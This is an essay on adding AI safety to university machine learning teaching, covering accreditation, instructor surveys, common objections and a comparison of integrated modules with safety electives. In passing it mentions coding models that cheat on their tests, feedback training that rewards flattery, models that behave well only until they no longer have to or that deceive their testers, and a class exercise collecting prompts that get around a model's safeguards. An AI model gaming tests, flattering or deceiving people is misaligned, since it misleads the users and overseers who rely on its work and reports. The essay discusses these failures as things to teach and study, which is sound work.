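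Every medical student learns that hand washing prevents infection. But Erasmus and colleagues (2010) reviewed 96 studies in *Systematic Review of Studies on Compliance with Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Hospital Care* and found a median compliance rate of 40%, with a lower rate among doctors than nurses.

In *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on Hand Hygiene of Health Care Workers* (2003), Lankford and colleagues observed staff and found that the odds of a worker washing their hands fell by about 80% when a senior colleague or a peer in the room did not wash. At those odds, a 40% washing rate would fall to about 12%. Some of the difference may come from the situation, since an emergency makes everyone less likely to wash. Still, more lectures on infection would probably do little for people who already know the rule.

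US medicine has tried to deal with this by looking at hospitals as well as schools. In 2012 the body that accredits training for junior doctors began a program of visits to teaching hospitals, partly to see how trainees take part in safety work.

### What machine learning has and lacks

| | Chemical engineering | Medicine | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the profession | Usually an accredited degree | An accredited degree and a license | No required degree or license |
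| Accidents with agreed causes | Public investigations, such as T2 | Well-studied types of error, disputed totals | Many known failures, few independent investigations |
| Ready-made materials | SAChE, since 1992 | WHO guides, since 2009 | Separate lectures, assignments and modules |
| Outside body with power over degrees | ABET | Accreditors and licensing boards | ABET, for departments that seek accreditation |

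Machine learning comes closest to the other two fields in its teaching materials. An instructor can borrow Stanford's assignments, Harvard's modules or the Mądry and Kolter tutorial on adversarial examples. But no professional society has assembled such materials into a set that covers every core course, as SAChE did for chemical engineering. Chemical engineering's experience also suggests that most departments would not use such a set just because it was available.

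ABET is preparing accreditation criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. In October 2024, it made CSAB, a computing accreditation society, responsible for these degrees. The criteria ABET proposed a year later list seven fundamental topics, including "Ethics and responsible AI", but do not mention safety or alignment. According to CSAB (2026), ABET's computing commission approved criteria for these degrees in July 2026, a final vote is due on November 6, and the criteria are to take effect in fall 2027.

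The proposed AI criteria are worded more weakly than the ones for chemical engineering. ABET's chemical engineering criteria require students to learn about hazards as part of designing and controlling a process. The proposed AI criteria list ethics separately from machine learning and the design of AI systems, so a department could meet the ethics requirement with a course on privacy and fairness and leave its deep learning course unchanged. A clause closer to the chemical engineering one would require programs to teach the design of AI systems, "including the ways they can fail and cause harm".

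The AI criteria apply only to degrees with AI, machine learning or a similar term in the title, so they will also miss most students who take a machine learning course. CSAB reports a separate proposal that would require every accredited computing degree to cover the responsible use of AI, with a decision due in fall 2027. But using AI responsibly is different from building it safely, and accreditation is voluntary. Leading computer science departments such as Stanford's and Carnegie Mellon's don't have it, and people can work in machine learning after taking only online courses.

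A few machine learning accidents could serve the purpose T2 serves for chemical engineers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The agency also criticized the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, and Uber's weak safety culture. An instructor could use the case to teach classification errors and incomplete objectives. But the agency investigated because the accident involved a vehicle. When a chatbot or a hiring program causes harm, the public often has to rely on the company's own account.

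The comparison with machine learning is weakest when it comes to what can be taught. A chemical engineering student can calculate how much cooling a reactor needs, and the answer will be roughly right in a real plant. Machine learning has comparable exercises for some failures, such as a faulty reward or a change in data from one hospital to another, and core courses could include them now. But it has no way to calculate whether a highly capable model will pursue what its designers intended. A rule requiring every department to teach alignment would therefore have to let courses discuss open problems as well as teach tested methods.

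A machine learning course may undermine its own safety lectures through its grading, much as hospital wards can undermine what medical students learn in lectures. Suppose students hear in week 3 that a model should be tested on data from a second hospital, but their project grade depends entirely on accuracy at the first. A student who spends a day on the extra test will probably score lower than one who spends it tuning the model. An instructor can fix this by giving marks for the test, which is easier than a medical school changing a hospital.

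## Why faculty leave safety out, and what answers the objections

Accreditors do not require safety content in most machine learning courses, so instructors usually decide whether to include it. In surveys, most computing instructors say they value ethics content. Those who leave it out mostly say that technical topics come first, that they can't change the course, or that another course should cover it. Nobody appears to have surveyed instructors about safety or alignment specifically. Lack of time is as serious an obstacle for safety as for ethics, but adversarial examples are a mathematical topic, so it is harder to argue that they don't belong in a mathematical course.

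### A survey of 138 computing instructors

Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, surveyed 138 people who taught computing in higher education, more than 90% of them in the United States. Nearly two-thirds said their main course included ethics. The researchers recruited through email and social media and did not pay participants. Their invitation welcomed opponents of ethics teaching, but the volunteers probably still favored the subject more than most instructors do.

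Among respondents, 93% agreed that students gain value from discussing ethics in computing classes, and 67% felt confident they could include it. But 68% said that including it takes a substantial amount of time, and 51% thought some computing topics have no ethical component. If the same people answered the questions about student value and ethical components, at least 44% saw value in discussing ethics but thought it didn't apply to some topics. An instructor with both views can support ethics teaching in general and still decide that their own course is an exception.

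Forty-two instructors said they left ethics out. About 17 of them reported specific barriers, and the other 25 said there were none. Smith and colleagues asked all 42 for their reasons and sorted the answers into six groups:

- Another course or department should teach ethics. One algorithms instructor preferred to defer to philosophers.
- Technical topics have priority.
- The course has nothing to do with ethics.
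- The instructor does not control the curriculum. One had to follow a textbook that left ethics out.
- The instructor lacks time, incentives or encouragement.
- Ethics distracts students from the core material.

About 40% of the instructors who left ethics out agreed with the last of these, but 76% of all respondents said that teaching ethics does not keep students from learning core topics.

Better materials or more time might persuade the 17 who reported barriers. The other 25 would first need a reason to want ethics in their course. Some may find that reason more easily in machine learning than in other subjects. One algorithms instructor, who was passionate about ethics but couldn't see where it fitted, said they would already be including it if they taught machine learning, where the connection is obvious.

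### What other surveys add

*Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 318 US computing educators, 56 of whom had never taught ethics. Of those 56, 46 explained why. The researchers also asked people who did teach ethics why they thought their colleagues didn't.

| Reason | Non-teachers, about themselves | Ethics teachers, about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
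| Little flexibility in course content | 57% | 48% |
| Other courses should cover it | 46% | 44% |
| Unfamiliar with ethics | 33% | 51% |
| Takes a substantial amount of time | 24% | 39% |

Ethics teachers were also more likely to think that their colleagues consider ethics less important than technical content. This reason was given by 47% of them, compared with 29% of those who don't teach ethics and were asked about their colleagues. Either group could be wrong. Those who don't teach ethics may blame a full course because that is easier than admitting they find ethics unimportant, while those who have made room for it may overestimate how much freedom others have.

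Administrators of degree programs report similar conflicts. Barkhuff also surveyed administrators at 81 US computing programs, according to Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs*. About 72% thought master's students should have to study ethics, but only 46% said their institution required it. One barrier was that an ethics course would displace a technical one.

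Instructors raise some of the same problems about adding technical material. In *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, Kahani and Jaskolka (2026) analyzed responses from 36 software engineering instructors about adding machine learning topics to their degrees. The instructors described overloaded programs, too few colleagues who knew both fields, and curriculum changes that take years. An instructor who turns down a safety lecture for these reasons is not necessarily hostile to safety.

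Some topics in that survey are close to safety content. Most respondents supported teaching students to monitor and debug models in use, but fewer than a quarter said their required courses covered this well enough. The sample was small, and it probably overrepresented people interested in machine learning because the researchers recruited through social media and required some knowledge of AI.

*Who Teaches AI Ethics?* (Aljedaani, Parthasarathy and Aljohani, 2026) surveyed 91 US instructors about including AI ethics in their classes and found strong support alongside persistent barriers. This is the closest survey to one on safety, but it is only a rough guide to attitudes toward safety, because an instructor who supports lessons on privacy and bias might still object to a lecture on alignment.

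### The syllabus is full

One session in 26 is about 4% of a course. If sessions last 75 minutes, a 15-minute discussion is less than 1%. The loss is larger than these percentages suggest, because the instructor has to drop a particular topic that students may need later. If advocates of ethics, safety, security, accessibility and energy efficiency each get one session, those five sessions take up 19% of the course.

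Dougherty answers this objection for courses on the theory of computation, which cover what computers can and cannot calculate. He points out that machine learning and software engineering instructors face the same pressure and have still made room for ethics. He recommends a 10- to 15-minute discussion after a major theorem, which leaves time for the proof.

This shows that instructors can fit ethics in, but discussions after six theorems would still take 60 to 90 minutes, or about one full session. Machine learning is also a weak precedent, since ethics appeared in only 12% of the technical courses in the 2019 syllabus study.

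A better reply is that the instructor can choose what to cut. A safety session only has to be more useful than the least useful session in the course, which might be a third lecture on network architectures. Some safety content needs no new session. A lecturer who already explains how to test a classifier can use testing on X-rays from a second hospital as the example.

Preparation is harder to avoid. *Embedded EthiCS* reports that instructors in Harvard's pilot found the burden modest, but philosophers did most of the work. An instructor working alone would have to find the X-rays, check the results and write the questions.

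### "I am not trained for this"

An instructor who teaches ethics badly may do more harm than one who leaves it out. Students could come away thinking that ethics is only opinion, or that a fairness formula settles ethical questions. One instructor in the survey by Smith and colleagues thought ethics belonged in computing classes but did not trust many computing instructors to teach it well. Asking instructors how confident they are can't resolve that concern, because someone who knows little about ethics may not realize it.

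Dougherty replies that the instructor only has to pose a question and let students reason about it, which also shows them an expert admitting uncertainty. This works if students already know enough to do that, but otherwise they may just exchange first impressions. In the survey by Barkhuff and colleagues, 72% of educators thought a team from several disciplines would teach computing ethics best, while only 5% wanted to leave it entirely to people outside computing.

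Teaching safety requires different knowledge, but machine learning instructors already have much of it. Someone who can derive backpropagation can learn the fast gradient sign attack in an afternoon, but may still be unfamiliar with alignment research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. An instructor in that position could start with robustness and add alignment later.

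### It does not belong in a mathematical course

Mathematical results hold regardless of who uses them, and some instructors see little place for ethics in courses that teach them. One described their course to Smith and colleagues as "a math class about computing" that raised few ethical issues. Another considered ethics essential for computer science students but thought it would be distracting and ineffective in a course on algorithms or discrete mathematics.

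Dougherty responds that mathematical models leave things out, and that choosing what to leave out is a value judgment. Treating hiring as a classification problem, for example, preserves whatever the loss function measures and discards the rest. He suggests that when students prove one problem can be converted into another, they also write a few lines about a real system that relies on such a conversion and what is lost in it.

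This is a good argument for discussing how people apply a theorem, but it doesn't make the proof itself an ethical matter. An instructor who only teaches proofs could reasonably leave hiring to another course. Leaving out safety is harder to justify, because some of it concerns the assumptions of the theorems.

Suppose a developer picks a classifier from N candidates using n training examples. A standard result in learning theory says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

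true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With a million candidates, 10,000 X-rays and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.9 percentage points. A model that gets 5% of its training X-rays wrong should therefore get at most 7.9% of new ones wrong. But the proof assumes that the new X-rays come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the probabilities of some events differ by up to 20 percentage points at the second hospital, the guarantee weakens to 27.9%. Students need to know this condition to understand the theorem properly, and covering it takes only a few minutes.

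Dougherty's own safety example needs similar care. He would have students use Rice's theorem to judge companies' claims, including claims to have verified that an AI system is aligned. The theorem says that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Engineers can still prove that one particular program has the property, so Dougherty goes too far when he concludes that such guarantees can never be total. The difference between deciding a property for every program and proving it for one would make a good exam question.

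### Students will disengage

*Faculty Perceptions of Challenges to Educating Engineering and Computing Students About Ethics* (Polmear, Bielefeldt and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 31 educators. Of these, 42% had encountered uninterested students, and 35% had met open resistance, such as complaints that ethics took time from the real content. But 58% had also found students interested. The researchers chose educators who seemed especially good at teaching ethics, so an average instructor might meet more resistance.

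Instructors also worry that students will punish them in course evaluations. One interviewee thought that faculty "live in fear of consequences that don't materialize in reality", but an instructor without a permanent job has more to lose if those consequences do occur.

The best evidence on what students accept comes from Aadarsh Padiyath's 2024 review. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *First-Paper Friday* (2024), he combined 13 reports on undergraduate courses into four theories of when students accept ethics teaching. Dougherty draws these findings from the review:

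- Students accept material that connects with their technical commitments and challenges them.
- They resist material that seems unrelated to the course.
- They resist scenarios in which they feel they have little power to act.
- If they see no value in an assignment and only the grade matters, they write what the grader wants.

These findings fit complaints from some Harvard students about sessions that seemed obvious or unrelated to the course. They also fit a case that Polmear and colleagues describe, in which students in a required course on ethical issues in software were indifferent until the instructor had them spend the semester advising a real client. But 13 reports are a small basis for four theories, and a student who enjoys a class may still learn little from it.

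Even engaged students may put technical training first. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), 474 respondents rated how much they valued ethics training and technical training on a scale from 1 to 6. Ethics averaged 4.63 and technical training 5.20. Few people rejected ethics, so the main risk is that students will treat it as the less important part of the course.

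Feeling powerless may be a bigger problem in a lecture on catastrophic risk. *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, by someone about to teach a safety course for the fourth time, warns that students may come to see misaligned AI as inevitable. It suggests emphasizing current work on alignment and governance and explaining how students could contribute. Having students find and repair a faulty reward for homework would also give them something they can do.

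### It brings politics into class

Georgia Tech lists fear of politics as one source of resistance to ethics, and Dougherty considers it the most serious objection he discusses. Instructors control grades, so if a lecture on predictive policing has an obvious right answer, students who disagree may hide their views. They may also stop trusting the technical material.

Dougherty distinguishes political questions, which concern how people live together, from partisan advocacy. He would have instructors ask questions rather than give answers, and grade students' reasoning rather than their conclusions. This protects students from having to agree with the instructor, but the questions can still be one-sided. Students will notice if every case involves a harmful company and none involves a harmful regulation. Instructors can reduce this problem by choosing cases that embarrass different sides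 and by having a colleague with different politics read the assignment.

Politics was not among the six reasons that Smith and colleagues recorded, though few people may want to give that reason in writing. Politics is also easier to avoid in most safety content. For example, whether a classifier fails at a second hospital is a factual question that people can answer without agreeing on how strictly governments should regulate AI companies.

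### The claims are speculative or disputed

Professors disagree publicly about the most serious risks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment was by far the most speculative risk they considered. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others had warned in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems. Both papers are about policy, but an instructor might reasonably conclude that a core course should leave these risks out until the experts agree.

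Expert disagreement about future risks would justify leaving out confident predictions of catastrophe and confident dismissals, but not failures that researchers have already measured, such as coding models that cheat on their tests. Core courses already teach other open questions, such as why very large neural networks work well on new data. An instructor could present the measured failures first, then explain that experts disagree about how much worse they will become, and assign one reading from each side.

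Technical material may also persuade more colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts. Machine learning researchers preferred safety material written for a machine learning audience, with more technical content and less philosophy.

### The material dates quickly

*Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports on discussions with 202 people involved in AI education. One instructor had to update an AI course every year, and another said any curriculum they found was probably already out of date. The researchers used an AI model to summarize the discussions and then checked the summaries, so the quotations are better evidence than the broad themes.

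These complaints were about AI courses in general, and nobody proposes to stop teaching deep learning because it changes. Much safety content stays relevant longer than the models it describes. The theorem on safe reward shaping dates from 1999, and Stanford's computer vision course has taught adversarial examples since 2016. Material on chatbots ages faster, as fast.ai's 2020 ethics lecture shows. An instructor can limit the work of updating by teaching principles in lectures and putting recent cases in readings or homework problems, which are easier to replace.

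### It is associated with one movement

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that AI safety rests on ideas from effective altruism, which seeks the most effective ways to do good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future. They described a community whose forums, career advice and prizes reinforce its own views. They were criticizing the research field, not how it is taught, but an instructor could fear that adding safety content would mean recruiting students to a cause.

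The speakers in a safety course can add to that impression. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Boaz Barak names seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI for his Harvard elective. Four worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind and three at organizations that specialize in AI safety. They know the subject well, but because none came from a university, students might assume that only AI companies and specialist organizations work on safety.

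Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed safety papers and argue that the field is much broader than its public image, and that framing it around human extinction excludes researchers with other concerns. A core course can teach everyday work on robustness without asking students to accept any view about the distant future. Where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is right, and students can test claims about reward hacking themselves. Alignment depends more on judgment, so an instructor should include critics in the reading.

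### What instructors say would help

Faculty most often ask for ready-made teaching materials. Barkhuff and colleagues found that 87% of those who had taught ethics wanted case studies or other active exercises, and 70% wanted sample assignments and grading guides. Only 3% had everything they needed. Smith and colleagues heard that material was easy to find online for introductory courses but scarce for advanced or specialized ones. Deep learning and reinforcement learning instructors would therefore need exercises written for their own courses, with data, code and solutions.

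About a third of the instructors who included ethics named collaboration within their institution as the most helpful resource. Instructors who had a professional community in which to discuss ethics were also more likely to teach it. This was the only statistically significant difference Smith and colleagues found between instructors who included ethics and those who did not. The community may have encouraged them, or instructors who already taught ethics may have looked for others who did. A department could test this with little effort by having two instructors of the same course write one safety assignment together.

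Instructors also need time, even when they have materials and colleagues to draw on. Before the accreditation rules changed, most chemical engineering departments had no required safety course, although free safety materials had been available for years. Smith and colleagues suggest that universities pay for new ethics material, reduce the teaching load of the person who writes it, or count the work toward tenure. Participants in discussions held by Cowit and colleagues also wanted time off from teaching to update their courses and learn to teach ethics. One young engineering professor told Polmear and colleagues that mentoring a student aid project was the best ethics teaching he did, but that publications and grant proposals would decide whether he got tenure.

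## Integrated modules compared with separate electives

A university can teach AI safety in a module within a core course, a separate elective, or both. A module reaches more students but teaches each of them far less. Researchers who compared the two formats in engineering ethics found that neither was consistently better, and nobody appears to have compared them for AI safety. The better format depends largely on the topic. In 75 minutes, students can learn to find a faulty reward, but they need weeks of preparation to judge whether a model is deceiving its testers.

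### The case for modules

A module reaches students who would never choose a course on safety. Someone who plans to build hospital software may have no interest in alignment but will still be taught it in a machine learning course that has a module. Students in courses without modules are not reached. Dougherty describes a review of 100 papers on teaching computing ethics, which found the work concentrated in a few areas, including machine learning, data science and introductory programming. That concentration does little harm for safety, because most of the material belongs in machine learning courses.

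Integrated modules also let students apply safety concepts while the related work is fresh. Students who have just trained an X-ray classifier can test it on a second hospital's images the same week. If they first hear about distribution shift in an elective a year later, they will have spent that year reporting accuracy on data that resembles their training data.

A module, especially one that counts toward the grade, can also show students that safety is part of competent work. If only the elective covers safety, they may conclude that it is a job for specialists. But tying every problem to a technique has a risk. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* raises the concern that educators may be reinforcing the idea that ethical challenges are mainly technical puzzles.

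Kopec and colleagues also argue that modules are easier to fit into a degree because they don't replace existing courses. Modules still take time from the course they join, whose syllabus is usually full.

### The case for electives

An elective gives students time to go beyond recognizing a problem. For example, a module can show that human feedback sometimes rewards flattery, but in an elective students can also read about several proposed remedies, try one and find out where it fails.

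A specialist can teach the elective, so the department needs one person who knows the research instead of five core instructors who each learn a little of it. The specialist can also change the readings every year without affecting the courses that depend on a core syllabus. For *CS 2881R*, a Harvard course on AI safety, Barak (2025) assigned five papers before the second class, including the DeepSeek-R1 report, published that year.

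Short modules can become superficial. *Ethics When You Least Expect It* describes a two-week data course with 3.5 hours for ethics. Teachers in such courses often have too many students and too little time for long discussions, role play or projects. The paperclip assignment in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* has five prompts for a two- to three-page paper, which leaves about half a page for each. The prompts include the orthogonality thesis (that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal), specification gaming, and the possibility that an AI behaves well only until it no longer has to. Students learn the terms but have little room to test the arguments, and some may wrongly think they have covered AI safety.

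### What student-hours measure

A student-hour is one student in class for one hour. Suppose a department can either give one 75-minute session to 500 students in a core course or offer 30 students an elective with 26 such sessions.

| | Module | Elective |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 500 | 30 |
| Class hours per student | 1.25 | 32.5 |
| Total student-hours | 625 | 975 |
| Student-hours per hour of teaching | 500 | 30 |

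The 625 student-hours are enough for a brief introduction in which every student could see one failure, learn one test for it and perhaps do a homework problem. With the 975 student-hours, a few students would learn the field well enough to read its main papers and complete a project.

The elective has 56% more student-hours, but that doesn't make it 56% better, because the total gives every hour equal weight and the 30th hour on a subject teaches something different from the first. Five hundred students who have each had one lecture cannot do the work of someone who has studied the subject for a semester. The 30 students who specialize, however, cannot check every model that the other 470 go on to build.

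The total also doesn't subtract what students would have learned anyway. People who choose a safety elective might otherwise have read the papers on their own, while most students in the core course would not. On the other hand, the module's total of 625 is correct only if everyone attends. It falls to 156 if only a quarter do, as at one optional ethics session in a Harvard programming course.

Even with perfect attendance figures, the department would have to decide what it wants the teaching to achieve. Suppose the module leads 25 of its 500 students to test models more carefully at work, and the elective leads five of its 30 students to do safety research. Which result is better depends on what employers and research groups lack, and nobody has measured either effect.

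### Three electives and what they hold

Niekum (2026) teaches alignment to graduate students in *CS 690S* at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Barak's course is also for graduate students. Tan and colleagues designed theirs for a science and engineering university in Japan and reported on it in 2026 at AAAI, a major AI conference.

| | Niekum | Barak | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
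| Class time | 26 sessions of 75 minutes (32.5 hours) | 13 sessions of 2¾ hours (about 36 hours) | 7 sessions of 3½ hours (24.5 hours) |
| Background | No formal prerequisites, but graduate machine learning and some reinforcement learning strongly recommended | Undergraduate machine learning, proofs, probability, information theory and Python | Open to students with very little machine learning |
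| Main topics | Learning from human behavior and feedback, robustness, interpretability, oversight | Model training, attacks, deception, interpretability, policy, economic and military effects | Machine learning basics, generative models, alignment, evaluation, governance |
| Work | Paper critiques, programming, quizzes, project | Advance reading, group experiments, project | Two team presentations and a report |

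Niekum's course introduces human-feedback training in its 12th session, after behavior cloning (copying a person's actions), reinforcement learning and several ways to infer a reward from behavior. It then spends four sessions on the subject, including one on models of human preference and one on performance guarantees. By comparison, the Stanford language-processing lecture on post-training set aside five minutes for the limitations of reward models.

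The reading alone would be too much to add to a core course. Niekum's students usually read two papers for each class and write a critique of each, around 40 in a semester. Each critique has to include a strength, a weakness and an idea for further work. The final project, worth 40% of the grade, should contain a new idea and about half as much material as a conference paper.

Barak's students run experiments as well as read about them, and a group presents one at each class. For the session on attacks, one team was to collect prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and another was to analyze how the model responds when it reasons for longer. The interpretability class listed four guest researchers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Few instructors of core courses could arrange that for one lecture. Barak also works at OpenAI. The course page discloses this as a potential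 conflict of interest, and Barak encourages students to use models from several companies.

The Japanese course required no programming. A typical session had 100 minutes of lectures, an hour of group discussion and half an hour of student presentations. For the final project, each team chose a risk, identified who it could harm, and proposed a test and a remedy. One team later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper.

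In a survey at the end of the Japanese course, 16 of 19 respondents said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety. These 16 students, who were rating themselves, made up fewer than half of the class of 35. Tan and colleagues also noticed that students who arrived knowing little machine learning found it harder to contribute until week 3 or 4, about halfway through the course. The first two weeks went mostly to basics such as overfitting, which students in a core course learn anyway, so a module placed after those lessons would not need to teach them.

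### Studies that compared the two formats

The most direct comparison comes from Georgia Tech, where about half of the engineering schools required a semester-long ethics-related course and the rest put modules in their own courses. Drake, Griffin and colleagues (2005), in *Engineering Ethical Curricula*, tested students before and after each kind of teaching. They used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read about moral dilemmas, such as a father deciding whether to steal food for his starving family, and judge which considerations matter most.

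According to a later summary by Drake and colleagues, 129 students took a full course with a philosopher. Another 109 took an industrial engineering course with an ethics module of two lectures, two short cases and a group assignment. A control group of 26 had no ethics teaching. Scores rose slightly in the full course and fell slightly in the course with the module, but neither group improved significantly more than the control group.

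With 26 students in the control group, the study could reliably detect only a benefit larger than about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the full course. The test also measures general moral reasoning, which may change little in a semester. Drake and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether students can recognize an ethical problem at work. Three of the four researchers later helped develop a test based on technical dilemmas, on which several separate ethics classes improved significantly more than a control group.

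Other evidence is mixed. A 2009 meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences found better results from separate seminars than from teaching embedded in existing courses, but the programs it compared also differed in their subjects, students and teachers. Researchers at three universities in the US Midwest then compared the two formats directly, expecting separate courses to do better. Students in both formats rated themselves higher than a control group did on considering other people's perspectives, confidence in handling ethical problems and willingness to act on their principles. The researchers found no significant difference between the formats.

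That result does not prove that the formats are equal. Only 150 of the 422 potential participants completed at least one measure both before and after the course. The embedded courses also contained a good deal of ethics. Their students rated the amount of ethical decision-making in their coursework at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.6 in the separate courses and 3.9 in the control group. A single 75-minute session would probably have scored much lower.

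*Microethics and Macroethics in Graduate Education for Scientists and Engineers* (Canary, Herkert and colleagues, 2012) compared four formats: a separate course, material embedded in a required science course, a course taught partly online, and ethics discussions in the laboratory. All four covered data management, conflicts of interest, military research and sustainability. *Assessing Ethics Education in Programs and Centers* (Canary and Herkert) reports that students in the partly online course had the highest final scores for knowledge, sensitivity to ethical issues and judgment, though only the difference in knowledge was statistically significant. Canary and Herkert call this course a "hybrid", meaning that it combined online and face-to-face teaching, so its success is not evidence for combining modules with a separate course.

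None of these studies gave both formats the same number of hours, so they cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of extra time. They also tested ethics rather than safety. General moral reasoning may be hard to teach in any format, but a skill such as finding a shortcut that a classifier has learned probably improves with practice. If so, an elective's extra hours would matter more for safety than they did in the ethics studies.

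### A required course, or both formats

A required safety course would reach as many students as a module and cover the material in as much depth as an elective. It would not depend on each core instructor's willingness to help, and a department could hire specialists to teach it. But for 500 students, 26 sessions of 75 minutes would take 16,250 student-hours, 26 times as many as the single module. The department would need 17 sections if classes were limited to 30 students. Each student would also have to give up another course.

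Larger classes reduce the cost of a required course but change how it is taught. Georgia Tech requires computing undergraduates to take an ethics course, which it once taught in small sections to encourage discussion. As enrollment grew, the course became a large lecture with smaller sessions run by teaching assistants. A required course can also make safety look separate from ordinary machine learning work.

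Combining the two formats deals with some of these problems. The Georgia Tech survey of more than 300 educators found strong support for a separate ethics class along with modules in technical courses. Drake and colleagues also recommended teaching ethics at several points in the degree and within the student's own discipline, though they had not tested this. Repetition may help students keep what they gain. At Toronto, students' confidence scores fell between semesters and later modules restored them, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*.

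For a department that can't require a full course, the cheapest combination is a graded module in each core course and one elective. The modules would let students find out whether the subject interests them. If 4% of the 500 students in the core course then chose the elective, they would fill 20 of its 30 places, and some of them would never have considered safety before the module. Their instructor could start with harder material.

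### Which topics fit a module

A topic suits a module if students already know the technique it depends on and can practice it in one class and a homework. Some topics take only one session but need a whole course because they build on many earlier sessions. Niekum spends one class on reward hacking and one on deception. Reward hacking comes fifth, right after reinforcement learning, so a core course could teach it in the same order. Deception comes 23rd, and students draw on earlier sessions on human feedback, interpretability and attacks.

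| Topic | Format | What students need first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a classifier on data from another source | Module | Training and test sets |
| Fooling a classifier with small changes | Module | Gradients |
| Finding and repairing a faulty reward | Module | Expected total reward |
| Why human feedback can favor flattery | Module | Language models and the reward formula |
| Supervising AI on tasks people can't check | Course | Human feedback and its failures |
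| Testing whether a model is deceptive | Course | Reward hacking, human feedback and interpretability |

An instructor can still mention the last two topics in a core course, for example by explaining why a long computer program is hard for raters to judge. But students who have only heard the problem described are not ready to evaluate proposed solutions.

Ethics teaching may also work better once students know their field. Bielby, Harding and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Different Curricular Approaches to Ethics Education on Ethical Reasoning Ability*, analyzed survey answers from 3,341 engineering students at 18 US institutions. Students who had heard an experienced engineer talk about ethics in a capstone course, usually a final-year project, scored 2.7 points higher on the Defining Issues Test than students who had not. Students who had heard such a talk in an introductory course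 scored 1.6 points lower than those who had not. Most other activities in introductory courses were also associated with lower scores.

Bielby and colleagues suggest that new students may not know enough engineering to absorb and apply the material. Because they surveyed each student only once, they could not show that the teaching caused the differences. They also found higher scores among students whose most memorable activity had required them to justify a decision rather than remember facts. An introductory AI course can therefore include safety, but it should use a problem students can solve with what they know, such as repairing a Pac-Man agent's reward.

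### When the instructor leaves

A module often exists because one instructor wanted it and prepared the material. A new instructor inherits the course title and official topics but may never receive the homework. Preparing the module again takes time, and the new instructor can drop it without breaking any rule. For example, the amount of ethics in Georgia Tech's other computing courses depends on who teaches them, and the material on society in Stanford's introductory AI course disappeared under new instructors within two terms.

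Suppose a course changes instructors once every five years on average, and half of new instructors drop the module. The module then has a 10% chance of disappearing each year. About 59% of such modules would survive five years, and 35% would survive ten.

An elective can also end when its teacher leaves, and another specialist may be harder to find than someone to teach one session. But its absence is easy to notice because students can no longer sign up for it. A machine learning course that loses its safety module keeps the same name and description, so the department may not notice the change.

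Departments can make a module less dependent on one person by having two instructors teach it and share the data, code and solutions. They can also add the skill it teaches to the official course description and include a question on it in a shared final exam. The exam question probably protects the module most, because a new instructor has to prepare students for it. If the question changes each year, for instance from data collected at a second hospital to data from a new scanner, students will need to understand distribution shift rather than memorize an answer.
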